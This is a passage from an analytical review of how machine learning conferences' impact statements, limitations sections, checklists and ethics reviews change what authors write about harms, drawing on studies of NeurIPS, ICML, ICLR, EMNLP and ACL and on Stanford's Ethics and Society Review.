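Requiring a position paper to describe an opposing view lets reviewers check that description. They can point out that nobody holds the view, or that its supporters have a better argument. The requirement may also make authors look for objections they would otherwise have ignored.

The rule also gives authors a reason to choose an opposing view they can rebut. They need to include only one, they write both sides, and the section counts toward the eight-page limit. Technical objections are attractive because an experiment can answer them, while no experiment can settle whether people should build superhuman AI.

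Yang and colleagues suspect that overworked reviewers prefer claims they can check, which would push authors further in this direction, but their data don't support this. Papers that proposed new directions had an average rating of 6.29 out of 10, and papers that proposed changes to existing practice averaged 6.24. This comparison groups papers by their main claim, though, and reviewers might still respond differently to the opposing views a paper discusses.

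Liu and van der Schaar's section shows that the requirement doesn't guarantee that a paper will name an opponent, and Hughes and colleagues discussed safety at length without being required to name one. Two papers can't show the rule's average effect. Researchers could get a better answer by applying the four questions to all 191 papers, because 96 came from ICML, where the section was compulsory, and 95 from NeurIPS in the same year, where it was optional. They would also need ICML papers from 2024, in case the two conferences attract different kinds of authors.

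ICML could easily strengthen the rule by asking authors to cite someone who holds the opposing view. It could also assign the paper to a reviewer who holds that view. Such people are not hard to find. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* appears in the same 2025 track as Liu and van der Schaar's paper, according to dblp, an index of computer science papers.

Critics could also write the objections themselves, and *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes a place to publish them. Critics have good reason to present the strongest argument, but their critiques usually appear after the paper they criticize. That delay matters less for a position paper than for a new method, which people can start using the day it appears.

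### Why few capabilities papers have the section

These rules don't apply to most capabilities research, because its authors report results rather than argue for a position. Google (2026) announced over 130 accepted papers and 6 position papers at ICML 2026, so position papers made up less than 5 percent of its total.

The conferences also turn away the position papers that most resemble capabilities research. *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025) reports that NeurIPS received 657 submissions and rejected 140 before review. Many submissions cited benchmark results to argue that the community should use the authors' own technical approach. Engelhardt and Gorman, who chaired the track, rejected these as better suited to technical reviewers. In its announcement for the following year, NeurIPS described this type of paper as "our method is superior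 and the community should adopt or investigate it".

This division is reasonable, since technical reviewers are better at judging whether a method is superior. ICML does the same, and tells authors who recommend their own new algorithm to submit to the main track. There they no longer have to respond to opposing views, and in many cases they can address the consequences of their work by copying ICML's ready-made impact statement.

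## Whether venue requirements changed what authors write

Before conferences required it, influential machine learning papers hardly ever mentioned harm. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Only one paper discussed negative effects of the work, and only one more mentioned that there might be any.

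These papers also say little about benefits to society. Of the papers, 68 mention no social need that the work might meet, and only 4 rigorously explain how it would meet one. They were written mainly for other researchers, and 96 treat performance as a virtue, while 84 treat efficiency as one. The sample is therefore probably closer to capabilities research than the later samples of all papers are.

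Famous papers aren't typical, and the team read only abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, so it would have missed a warning in an appendix. If half of the papers were from 2018 and 2019 and both exceptions were among them, the share for those years would be 4 percent instead of 2, which is still very low. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2023 review of research on AI-generated audio, which found that fewer than 10 percent of papers discussed any possible negative impact.

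A venue requirement can affect whether authors write about safety objections, how much they write, and how specific the text is to their paper. These outcomes need separate measurements, because authors can comply with most requirements by writing a few sentences that would fit any paper.

### Most authors write what a conference requires

The table compares passages from conferences with different rules. The figures for NeurIPS come from Ashurst and colleagues (2020) and Liu and colleagues (2021), those for ACL and EMNLP from Thaeprasit and colleagues, and those for the music conference ISMIR from Barnett and colleagues. Limitations sections are the clearest test of whether a mandate changes what authors write, although a limitation isn't necessarily a harm.

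| Conference | Passage | Rule | Papers with the passage | Median words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Impact statement | Required | 100%, including 10% opt-outs | 138 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Impact statement | Encouraged | 32.9% | 113 (main text only) |
| ACL 2022 | Limitations section | Optional | Under 10% | 171.5 |
| EMNLP 2022 | Limitations section | Required | 97.8% | 138 |
| EMNLP 2025 | Limitations section | Required | 100% | 139 |
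| ISMIR 2024 | Ethics statement | Optional | 28% | 148 |

The best evidence is from 2022. The limitations section was optional at ACL in May, and fewer than one paper in ten had one. EMNLP required the section that December, and nearly every paper included it. Many of the same researchers write for both conferences, so the requirement is the most likely explanation for such a large change in seven months. ACL made the section compulsory in 2023, and 98.9 percent of its papers had one.

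A rule can also raise the share of published papers that include the section because organizers reject papers that break it. That can't be the main explanation here, because EMNLP's organizers accepted 1,376 papers in 2022, far more than the few authors who already wrote the section voluntarily could have supplied.

EMNLP threatened to reject papers without a limitations section, but 30 of the papers it accepted in 2022 lacked one. Of these, 20 discussed limitations elsewhere and 10 didn't discuss them at all. By 2025, all 3,214 accepted papers complied.

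Thaeprasit and colleagues counted only dedicated sections, so their figures exclude any weakness that a 2021 paper admitted in its conclusion. Some of the increase may therefore come from authors who responded to the rule by moving such admissions into a separate section rather than writing new ones.

NeurIPS provides the opposite test because it withdrew its requirement after a year. The share of papers with an impact statement fell from 100 to 32.9 percent, so most authors apparently wouldn't have written one by choice. But a third is still far more than the 2 percent in the older sample. Liu and colleagues also searched appendices and counted statements that described only benefits, but these differences are unlikely to explain the gap. NeurIPS still encouraged authors to discuss harm and asked about it in the checklist, and many authors had written a statement the year before. Any of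 these could have kept the share above its old level.

### A paragraph, whatever the rule

These passages vary much less in length than in frequency. The typical author writes one paragraph, whether the passage is compulsory or optional and whether it concerns ethics or limitations. The example statement that NeurIPS gave authors in 2020 had 191 words, and the average statement that year had 169.

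The median statement length at NeurIPS fell from 138 words in 2020 (136 according to Liu and colleagues) to 113 in 2021, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2021 text counted toward the page limit, so authors had a reason to be brief. Some also moved the discussion to an appendix, and the 113-word median covers only the main text. Of the 2021 papers with a statement, 80.7 percent had one in the main text and 28.9 percent had one in an appendix.

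The decline is much larger when length and frequency are combined. In 2020, half of all papers had a statement of at least 138 words. In 2021, about 27 percent of papers had a statement in the main text, and half of those statements were at least 113 words long, so about 13 percent of all papers had one that long.

At ACL, the median limitations section shrank from 171.5 words in 2022, when it was optional, to 138 in 2023, when it became compulsory. The drop could have occurred without anyone writing less, because the 2022 sections came only from authors who chose to include one and presumably had more to say.

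### Whether authors became more specific

Thaeprasit and colleagues counted how many distinct kinds of limitation each limitations section contained. The average rose from 1.63 at ACL 2020 to 3.02 at EMNLP 2025, while the median length stayed at about 140 words. They conclude that authors now fit more kinds of limitation into the same space instead of describing a few at length.

This count measures how many limitations a paper names, not how specific they are. "We tested only English, only small models and only one dataset" counts as three limitations, but a reader wouldn't know from it what would go wrong in German. A whole paragraph explaining that the system confuses drug names that differ by one letter would count as one, although it would be far more useful to a hospital.

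The kinds of limitation also changed. The share of sections that mentioned a limit on the study's scope rose from about 30 percent in 2020 to over 65 percent in 2025. The fastest-growing type was the admission that the authors had tested only models up to a certain size. Weaknesses in the method itself became less common after 2021, and scope limits overtook them at almost exactly the time of EMNLP's mandate. One possible reason is that authors who have to write something choose the limitation that is easiest to admit, since no study can test everything. Another is that language models became so large that many university teams couldn't afford to test the biggest ones. Thaeprasit and colleagues say their data can't separate the effect of the rule from such changes.

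They also compared 29 research areas and found that authors in different areas report much the same limitations. Only 32 of the 1,160 combinations of area and limitation differed significantly from the average for the field. If authors were mainly describing weaknesses particular to their own work, one might expect larger differences between areas such as translation and summarization. But many of the combinations are rare, and the researchers used a strict statistical threshold, so the test would have missed smaller differences.

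The NeurIPS studies don't use a single measure of how specific impact statements were in both 2020 and 2021, but two music conferences, ISMIR and NIME, allow a rough comparison of optional and required statements. At ISMIR, where statements were optional, the 29 that discussed ethical implications named 17 different harms between them. Thirteen of the statements discussed copyright and eight discussed lost jobs. At NIME, where statements were required, they seldom went beyond the topics in the conference's instructions. The optional statements were better, but only 22 percent of ISMIR's papers included one. NIME's instructions also hardly mention harm, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of requiring statements.

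### What it takes to credit a rule

The effect of a rule is the difference between what authors wrote and what the same authors would have written without it. Nobody can observe the second quantity, but researchers can estimate it from a similar conference whose rule stayed the same:

effect = change at the conference with the new rule − change at the comparison conference

EMNLP introduced its rule a year before ACL, so each venue can serve as a comparison for the other. The table gives the average number of kinds of limitation per section.

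| Conference | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 2.44 (optional) | 2.47 (optional) | 2.89 (required) |
| EMNLP | 1.70 (optional) | 2.49 (required) | 2.89 (required) |

Between 2021 and 2022, the average rose by 0.79 at EMNLP, which had introduced the rule, and by 0.03 at ACL, which had not. The difference, 0.76, is the estimated effect of the rule. Between 2022 and 2023, the average rose by 0.42 at ACL, which had by then introduced the same rule, and by 0.40 at EMNLP, where the rule hadn't changed, so the estimated effect was only 0.02.

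The larger estimate depends on very few early papers. According to the study's totals, at most 112 of the EMNLP sections date from 2020 and 2021 combined. The ACL 2020 figure of 1.63 appears to come from just 19 papers that included the section voluntarily, so the headline rise from 1.63 to 3.02 compares those papers with more than 3,000 from a different conference.

The method of measurement changed too. Thaeprasit and colleagues took the older sections from an existing collection and extracted those from EMNLP 2022 onward with their own software. This is probably a small problem, since the software's output was consistent with the collection for the one set of papers they checked. The change in the codebook matters more. The AI model labeled the sections from 2020 to 2022 in a single round, starting from 18 categories of limitation. It could propose new categories, but in tests it did so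 in only 60.6 percent of the cases where people thought one was needed, and it usually put the rest in an existing category. The researchers added most of the new categories before the 2023 round. With more categories available, the model could find more distinct limitations in similar text, which may explain why the figures for both conferences rose by about 0.4 that year.

These averages also leave out papers without a limitations section. If those count as zero, ACL authors disclosed an average of fewer than 0.25 kinds of limitation per paper in 2022 (less than 10 percent of papers had a section, and those sections averaged 2.47 kinds) and 2.86 in 2023. Some of this more than tenfold increase may be text that authors moved from elsewhere. The rule greatly increased how much authors disclosed in dedicated sections across the conference, but its effect on the quality of a typical section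 remains unclear.

Language models complicate the comparison for later years, because authors now use them to write. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* cites an estimate that, by January 2024, authors had used a language model to substantially modify 17.5 percent of computer science abstracts on arXiv. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) scored the rhetoric in abstracts of 8,485 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. The scores rose sharply from 2023, and among the most recent papers, those with higher estimated use of language models scored higher. These studies cover abstracts, not limitations sections. But authors can easily ask a chatbot to write a short paragraph on limitations, and it is likely to list several briefly, which is the pattern Thaeprasit and colleagues found. Chatbots can't explain the sudden rise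 in the number of limitations sections at EMNLP 2022, because authors submitted those papers in June and ChatGPT came out in November.

Authors may also have been moving toward more disclosure even without the requirements. *Decoding Large-Language Models* (2024), a review of language model research, found that 43 percent of the papers it covered explicitly acknowledged limitations and ethical considerations, with a higher share among recent papers. The review suggests that this is partly because of venue requirements and partly because of a growing belief that limitations matter. A simple comparison of 2020 with 2025 would attribute the effects of both to the requirements.

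When NeurIPS made the broader impact statement optional in 2021, it also changed its instructions, page limit and ethics review, so researchers can't tell which change caused any difference in what authors wrote that year. All of the samples also consist largely of accepted papers, so they don't show how authors responded in papers that were rejected.

### Checklist answers and ICML statements

A useful measure of a checklist's success is whether it leads authors to discuss safety objections more in their papers. The number of answers is a poor measure because the checklist requires every author to answer.

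*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* provides a little evidence. Before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline, volunteers submitted 234 papers with their checklists to an AI assistant, which suggested improvements. Many had answered "not applicable" to the question on societal impacts, although the study doesn't give a percentage. In 40 cases an author submitted the same paper twice, and 3 of these authors changed their answer on impacts from "not applicable" to "yes". When authors rewrote a justification, the new version was more than twice as long in over half of cases.

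Longer justifications don't necessarily mean better papers. The researchers also found that an author could get a more lenient verdict from the assistant by having an AI model rewrite the justifications with made-up content. The authors in the experiment volunteered and received detailed feedback, so they probably took more care than most.

Papers that answer "yes" vary in how much they tell readers. *Jet-Long* (2026), which is about helping language models process longer texts efficiently, answers "yes" and directs readers to an appendix on benefits and negative impacts, which it says separates measured results from possible benefits such as energy savings. *Scaling RL to Long Videos* (2025) also answers "yes", but its justification mostly repeats the question and doesn't tell readers where to look. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics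 paper, answers "no" and admits that its authors "did not address any negative societal impacts". *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) says its research is foundational and "has no direct societal impact". That answer follows a hint in the instructions, which say the conference expects many papers to be foundational.

Jinnath and Zhao found that every paper at EMNLP 2025 had a limitations section, but more than half of the main-track authors dismissed potential risks on the checklist. Requiring a limitations section had therefore not led most authors to discuss risks.

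The effect of ICML's impact statement is harder to evaluate. A before-and-after comparison would have to account for ICML's 2023 question to authors about whether they had discussed negative impacts, which came a year before the statement was required. Researchers could compare the change at ICML between 2023 and 2024 with the change at ICLR, where ethics statements stayed optional. They would also have to read the statements themselves, because software could badly misjudge some.

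*Tool-Genesis* (2026) is an extreme example. This preprint presents a test for AI agents that create their own tools, a subject whose risks might well interest readers. Its "Impact Statement" section contains only the instructions from ICML's template, which begin by reminding authors that they are "required" to write one. The instructions are about 170 words long, so a program that measured only presence and length would rate this statement above the NeurIPS median.

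### The predictions of 2021

In early 2021, Prunkl and colleagues drew on experience with ethics boards and research funders to predict the possible effects of the NeurIPS requirement. They hoped that authors would anticipate applications and risks, that researchers and policymakers would act on the warnings, that writing the statements would make people more aware of the issues, and that the statements would show where the field agreed or disagreed.

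Ashurst and colleagues found some evidence of greater awareness and better coordination in the 2020 statements. Most authors made an attempt, a few wrote long and careful analyses, and the common themes showed which concerns the field already recognized. Ashurst and colleagues also cite Abuhamad and Rheault's survey of NeurIPS authors, in which some supporters of the requirement valued the thinking it prompted more than the statement itself, and 16 percent of respondents sought outside help. These benefits are real but modest. Many authors may mention a theme because they know it from the news rather than because they found it by examining their own work.

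Prunkl and colleagues also feared that statements would be uninformative or biased, and that a short exercise would trivialize a difficult subject. The evidence for poor quality is fairly strong. The great majority of surveyed authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half spent less than one. It is harder to show that spending so little time trivialized ethics, because an hour may be enough for a paper that proves a theorem with no obvious use.

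In an earlier experiment by Owen and Goldberg, scientists who applied for nanotechnology grants had to list the possible environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Very few addressed environmental effects and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Authors similarly filled their limitations sections mainly with technical weaknesses they knew how to describe.

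Prunkl and colleagues warned that authors would write poor statements if they had too little guidance and boilerplate if the guidance was too prescriptive, and this prediction has held up well. NeurIPS gave very little guidance in 2020, and authors disagreed about what the statement was for. Some wrote only about benefits, some only about effects on their own technical field, and others worked through the four bullet points in the template. NIME and ICML gave authors wording they could follow or copy, and some authors did little more than that.

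Other dangers on the list would not be visible in the papers. Researchers might come to resent the whole subject, split into hostile camps, or feel safe because a statement exists. Surveys repeated over several years could detect these changes.

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), which draws on interviews about ethics at security conferences, reports that in 2025 USENIX Security became the first of the four leading computer security conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. The interviewees had mixed feelings about the rule, and some of the sections were vague. One argument for the rule was that the worst problems occur in papers by people who "don't realize that ethics is applicable". Those people wouldn't write an optional statement. A required section at least makes them consider ethics, and the conference allows an extra page for it, so the burden is small.

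The hope that authors would act on what they wrote has the least evidence behind it. Even when a reviewer objects directly, authors often change only the text, or nothing. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) found relevant changes to methods or procedures in only 76 of 446 papers that authors made public again after an ethics flag and a rejection or withdrawal.

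## Whether ethics review changes the research itself

An ethics flag lets someone other than the author decide that a harm needs attention. But the flag usually comes after the research is finished, so the easiest way for the authors to respond is to add another paragraph to the paper.

### From a flag to a decision

The organizers of NeurIPS 2021 left the fullest account of how a flag works. Bengio, Raji and colleagues, in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, describe these steps:

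1. A technical reviewer ticks a box on the review form and names the expertise the paper needs, such as privacy or legal compliance.
2. Software assigns two ethics reviewers from a pool of 105.
3. The ethics reviewers post comments. The authors have already seen their technical scores.
4. The authors can reply, and the other reviewers can join the discussion.
5. The area chair weighs both kinds of review and decides. Serious cases go to the program chairs and ethics chairs.

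Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs rejected one paper on ethical grounds, because its authors couldn't have made the necessary changes before the final version was due. They accepted eight others on condition that the authors make changes, and all eight were eventually accepted. One more paper was rejected from a separate track for datasets, partly for ethical reasons. Bengio and colleagues called the process "educational, not prohibitive", which fits these numbers. According to Liu and colleagues, except for the conditional acceptances, nobody checked before acceptance whether authors had followed the ethics reviewers' recommendations.

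Flagged papers had a lower acceptance rate, 16 percent compared with 25.6 percent for all submissions. The flag may not have caused this, since some reviewers flagged papers only because they thought the results were badly presented.

ICLR filtered its ethics flags more heavily in 2023. Five program chairs went through 190 flagged papers and sent some to an ethics committee, which discussed at least 20 in detail. They gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. A flagged paper that was rejected may therefore have received no ethics review beyond one technical reviewer's remark.

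### What ethics reviewers ask for

Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2021. The sample includes every accepted paper that had an ethics review, plus rejected papers whose authors chose to make their reviews public. The reviews of 215 other rejected papers remain private, so some of the worst cases may be missing. A review can appear in more than one row of the table.

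| What the ethics reviewer recommended | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adding material | 64 | 66.7% |
| Identifying or discussing an ethical issue | 49 | 51% |
| Mitigating a harm | 26 | 27.1% |
| Removing material | 6 | 6.3% |

Even the mitigation row includes requests for added text. One paper demonstrated a privacy attack, and its reviewer wrote that a defense would be ideal but that "a more robust discussion" of possible protections would also be useful. Another reviewer raised two concerns and said the authors did not have to fix them but should explain how they affected the model's value.

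Few reviewers asked for anything to be removed, but those requests called for larger changes to the research. One reviewer asked a team to stop using 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The team agreed to use another dataset and explained that it had used this one "simply because" an earlier ICLR paper had. Another reviewer recommended dropping experiments that predicted whether people were attractive.

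Ethics reviewers ask for text partly because they have nothing else to assess. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) includes interviews about peer review at security conferences, in which participants said they relied heavily on what authors chose to report. One doubted that a reviewer could determine whether research "was done ethically".

Authors answered 56 of the 96 public reviews, and each time they were willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. Across the whole conference, they answered 140 of 452 reviews. If the two counts are comparable, authors replied to 58 percent of the public reviews, which mostly concern accepted papers, and to about 24 percent of the rest. Some of the other authors had withdrawn their papers, and many had probably seen scores too low to be worth contesting.

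In 14 reviews, the ethics reviewer treated the problem as common to the paper's whole subfield. Some reviewers used this as a reason to let the paper through, as authors do in their own impact statements. One wrote that malicious use "doesn't seem particularly unique" to the type of image generator in question and shouldn't prevent acceptance. Another excused a team's use of two questionable datasets because the datasets were well established. Others rejected this reasoning. When one team responded that every other approach needed as much data as its own, the reviewer called the response an important first step that didn't address the core issues.

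In capabilities research, an objection to one general training method usually applies to competing methods as well. Rejecting one team's paper for a fault that many published papers share would be unfair, but an ethics reviewer can still ask the team to address it.

### How reliable a flag is

In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two independent committees, which allowed a rare test of consistency. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 of these papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags were not purely random. Even so, each committee's reviewers did not flag about seven in eight of the papers flagged by the other's.

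The ethics reviewers disagreed too. The percentages that Bengio and colleagues report for papers with two ethics reviews imply that both reviewers said there was no ethical issue in about 35 percent of cases, only one said so in 26 percent, and neither did in 39 percent.

Similar problems arose the following year. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 103 of 419 flagged papers in the main track had no apparent ethical issue. Reviewers flagged over 112 papers without explaining why, partly because the form had no space for an explanation. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* avoid this by requiring a justification with every flag.

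Reviewers also missed papers, and in both years the organizers found some of them by searching for topics that had caused trouble before, such as surveillance and biometric data. A search like that wouldn't find a paper on a general method for training agents, because the objection to it doesn't involve those topics.

### Following rejected papers to their next version

All of this concerns a single round of review. Nishi and colleagues examined what authors do afterwards, when the reviewers who objected can no longer affect the outcome. They used ICLR because it makes all submissions and reviews public after decisions, while NeurIPS and ICML release rejected papers only if the authors agree.

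The team collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, along with 185,194 reviews, and found 2,498 submissions with an ethics flag. The data for 2021 didn't include flags. The yearly number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of all the flagged submissions, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

Authors often change a paper's title, coauthors or scope before resubmitting it, so the team couldn't match papers by title alone. It searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, for variants of the title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. The team ranked the 6,618 candidates by similarity and publication year, read the top 601 alongside the original papers, and concluded that 446 were later versions of the same project.

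For each pair, the researchers found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They classified new wording about limitations, harms or claims as rhetorical; changes to consent, data access, release or oversight as procedural; and changes to data, models, evaluations or experimental design as methodological.

| Change on the flagged point | Papers | Share |
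|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

The last three groups contain the 76 papers (17 percent) with real changes, such as removing identifiers from data, adding safety evaluations, obtaining consent or restricting access. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they don't report how often they agreed. Some cases must have been hard to label, such as when a later version mentions approval by an ethics board. The authors may have sought approval because of the flag, or they may have already had it and forgotten to say so.

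### Promises made while the scores could still change

Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers to learn why authors made changes, which comparing two versions of a paper doesn't show. They chose the papers to cover different outcomes: 11 with apparent changes to the research, 8 with none, and 6 in which the authors already followed the practice in question.

Authors often answered the ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, then left the concession out of the later version. The study doesn't report how often this happened. Authors have a clear incentive to do this, because reviewers can raise their scores during the discussion but have no influence after a rejection. They also have little reason to expect the next reviewers to ask about a dropped promise, since two NeurIPS committees rarely flagged the same paper. Some may have run out of space at a conference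 with a shorter page limit.

Ethical concerns were seldom the obstacle to acceptance, so authors had more to gain by answering the technical complaints. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised an ethical concern. In one case, that reviewer gave the paper a 6, while reviewers who raised no such concern gave it a 4 or 5.

The team also invited 25 researchers to half-hour interviews, and three accepted. One described the resubmitted papers as "mostly similar", with additions such as another table. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results almost unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". The third called review "really about an editorial process", but that researcher's team had made large changes to their study. They cut the part that reviewers objected to and recruited 5,000 participants for another round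 of annotation. The paper doesn't establish whether the ethics flag prompted these changes.

### How far the 17 percent can be trusted

The 446 traced papers are only 24 percent of the 1,857 projects. Authors may have abandoned the other 1,411, not yet published them, or changed them so much that the search missed them. Because the search looked for similar papers, it was more likely to find projects that had changed little. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed projects that authors gave up because of a flag. If flags had led authors to abandon or completely redesign just a tenth of the missing projects, the number of affected projects would nearly triple, from 76 to 217.

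About 640 flagged papers that weren't rejected or withdrawn are also missing, and ICLR required changes to some of them before accepting them. Researchers who avoided a project, or designed it more carefully, because they expected an ethics review are missing too, since they don't appear in any sample of flags.

Many flags are also mistaken, and authors are right to leave the research alone in those cases. If 35 percent of the 446 flags had no basis, as the NeurIPS figures might suggest, and all 76 changes followed valid flags, then authors still changed the research in response to only 26 percent of valid flags.

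New wording can also be a complete answer. If a reviewer's only complaint is that a paper on recognizing people by their walk never mentions surveillance, a good paragraph on surveillance resolves it. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS asked for added material in two thirds of their reviews, so it would be odd to treat every author who supplied it as having resisted. Adding the 153 papers with new wording to the 76 gives 229, or 51 percent, in which authors visibly responded. This argument does not apply to the 217 papers with no change.

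The figure could also be too high. Teams revise rejected papers for many reasons, and some of the 76 would have added an evaluation or cleaned their data without a flag. The study has no comparison group. A stronger version would include resubmitted papers that had similar problems but no flag, and would not tell the coders which papers had been flagged.

The largest gap in the evidence on safety objections is what the flags were about. Nishi and colleagues don't break down the 446 papers by type of concern. NeurIPS published such a breakdown for 2023, when reviewers flagged 122 of 395 main-track papers for discrimination or bias, 91 for privacy and security, and 76 for inappropriate applications. The reviewers' form had no category for loss of control, and Liu and colleagues don't report it as a theme of the ethics reviews.

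Authors can often fix a privacy problem without changing the main result, for example by blurring the faces in a dataset. But if reviewers object that a new method lets agents rewrite themselves faster than people can check, the main result may itself be the danger. Authors would then have to restrict the release or give up the paper, and probably fewer than 17 percent would do so. Nobody has tested this, and reviewers may raise such objections too rarely to test it.

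### Telling the next conference about a flag

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper should confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag, its category, and whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the issue. The technical reviewers wouldn't see the earlier review, the scores or the name of the conference, so an old rejection wouldn't count against the paper.

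This would remove much of the benefit of dropping a promise, and it would take authors very little effort. But mistaken flags would also follow a paper from one conference to the next, and with 1,100 flags at ICLR in a single year, ethics reviewers would spend a lot of time dismissing them. Limiting disclosure to flags that an ethics reviewer had upheld would help, though ICLR would first have to send more of its rejected papers to ethics reviewers. Disclosure would also be hard to enforce, since a conference can look up an earlier flag at ICLR but usually not at NeurIPS or ICML.

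Conferences could make the results of ethics review easier to study with almost no extra work. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) recommends that organizers publish the number of ethics reviews and their broad outcomes while keeping the details confidential. Those figures would at least include the rejected papers that Liu and colleagues couldn't see. NeurIPS has since let authors decide whether to make their ethics reviews public, so a repeat of Liu and colleagues' study might cover even fewer papers.

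### Reviewing before the work is done

The other main proposal is to review earlier. Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences require an ethics submission before authors can submit the full paper. The program chairs of NAACL 2021, a language-processing conference, had reached a similar view after accepting six papers conditionally and rejecting one. They write in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* that ethics review should happen "as much as possible prior to paper submission" and that a program committee isn't the best group to do it.

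A conference would struggle to review every project in advance. NeurIPS had 12,345 main-track submissions in 2023 and 396 volunteer ethics reviewers. With two reviewers per paper, each reviewer would have had to read about 62 plans, and NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to take no more than five. The conference would need some kind of quick screening, which would probably miss the same papers that reviewers miss now.

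Funders handle far fewer projects and have more leverage. At Stanford, researchers who apply to a large AI funding program must complete an Ethics and Society Review before they receive the money. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year. Applicants write a page or more on the risks to society and how their research design will reduce them. After the program picks the proposals it wants to fund, at least two faculty members from different fields read each one. The panel then either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond to its concerns, sometimes more than once.

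Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, much as authors do in published papers. In response, the organizers required applicants to state what they would do about the risk.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year, asked for a response on 16, and eventually supported all of them, although at least one panelist had wanted to veto several. In a survey of lead researchers on the 35 smaller grants, 23 replied, and 58 percent of them said the review had influenced their design. In interviews, though, only four of 16 interviewees could name a concrete change, while six others said it was too early to tell. One of the four was rethinking the project's guiding question to put privacy first. Another interviewee said the panel's concerns might have changed the project if the data had not already been collected.

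These results come from the team that runs the review, and they rely on researchers' self-reports. Some of those researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. Comparing the 25 percent who named a change with the 17 percent at ICLR therefore doesn't prove that earlier review works better. A simpler argument for earlier review is that researchers can change a plan more easily than a finished experiment.

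Even early review may change only what a team writes in its papers. A team developing sensors to detect stress at work acknowledged that oppressive employers might use them. After a meeting and a written exchange, the team promised to explain the design's privacy protections in all its papers, and the panel accepted this. A team building AI tutors faced the worry that schools would use them to replace teachers. It made a firmer commitment, promising to design the tutors on the assumption that a teacher is in the room.

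Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that runs the funding program, reports that the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. It lists seven risks, which don't include loss of control. The most common were bias (80 percent of projects), deliberate misuse (61 percent) and worsening inequality (60 percent).

One case came close to a safety objection to a capability itself. Researchers planned software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realized that someone could use it to design poisons. They proposed publicizing its intended uses and monitoring how people used it. The ethics review panel encouraged stronger measures, so the team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. The review's staff then began developing guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

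The Stanford panel has leverage only over people who want its grants. A company that pays for its own research can ignore it, and a professor can look for money elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie a similar review to something their own researchers need, such as permission to hire. For a team that trains large models, computing time would be a more natural choice, because the team could still change its plan if the review came before a big training run.

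## Why researchers write this way

Conferences and funders could choose better remedies if they knew why authors write so little about harm. Training would help researchers who can't foresee the effects of their work, but would do little for those who see a danger and expect reviewers to ignore it. Five explanations fit at least part of the evidence:

1. Authors sincerely judge the risk to be small.
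2. They regard effects on society as outside a scientist's task.
3. They lack the knowledge to foresee those effects.
4. Reviewers and employers reward other things.
5. Safety has become a separate specialty, so authors expect other people to handle it.

An author can have several of these reasons at once. The surveys and interviews cover many kinds of researchers, so they can't show how common each reason is among capabilities researchers.

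### The risk may seem small

An impact statement may be short because the authors expect little harm. Most papers have few readers outside their field, and authors usually know better than an outside critic what their method can do. If this explanation is right, authors who expect serious harm should write more, and researchers' answers to confidential surveys should match what they publish.

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers at 10 North American universities. All did applied work that had led or could lead to systems for the public, and nine worked mainly in AI or related areas. Many thought their own research was unlikely to do enough harm to need attention. One language researcher said that people who wanted to produce fake news at scale "probably wouldn't even have used our model". That may well be true, but none of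 the researchers who felt this way could explain at what stage their work would need a closer look, so it is doubtful that they had judged each project's risk separately.

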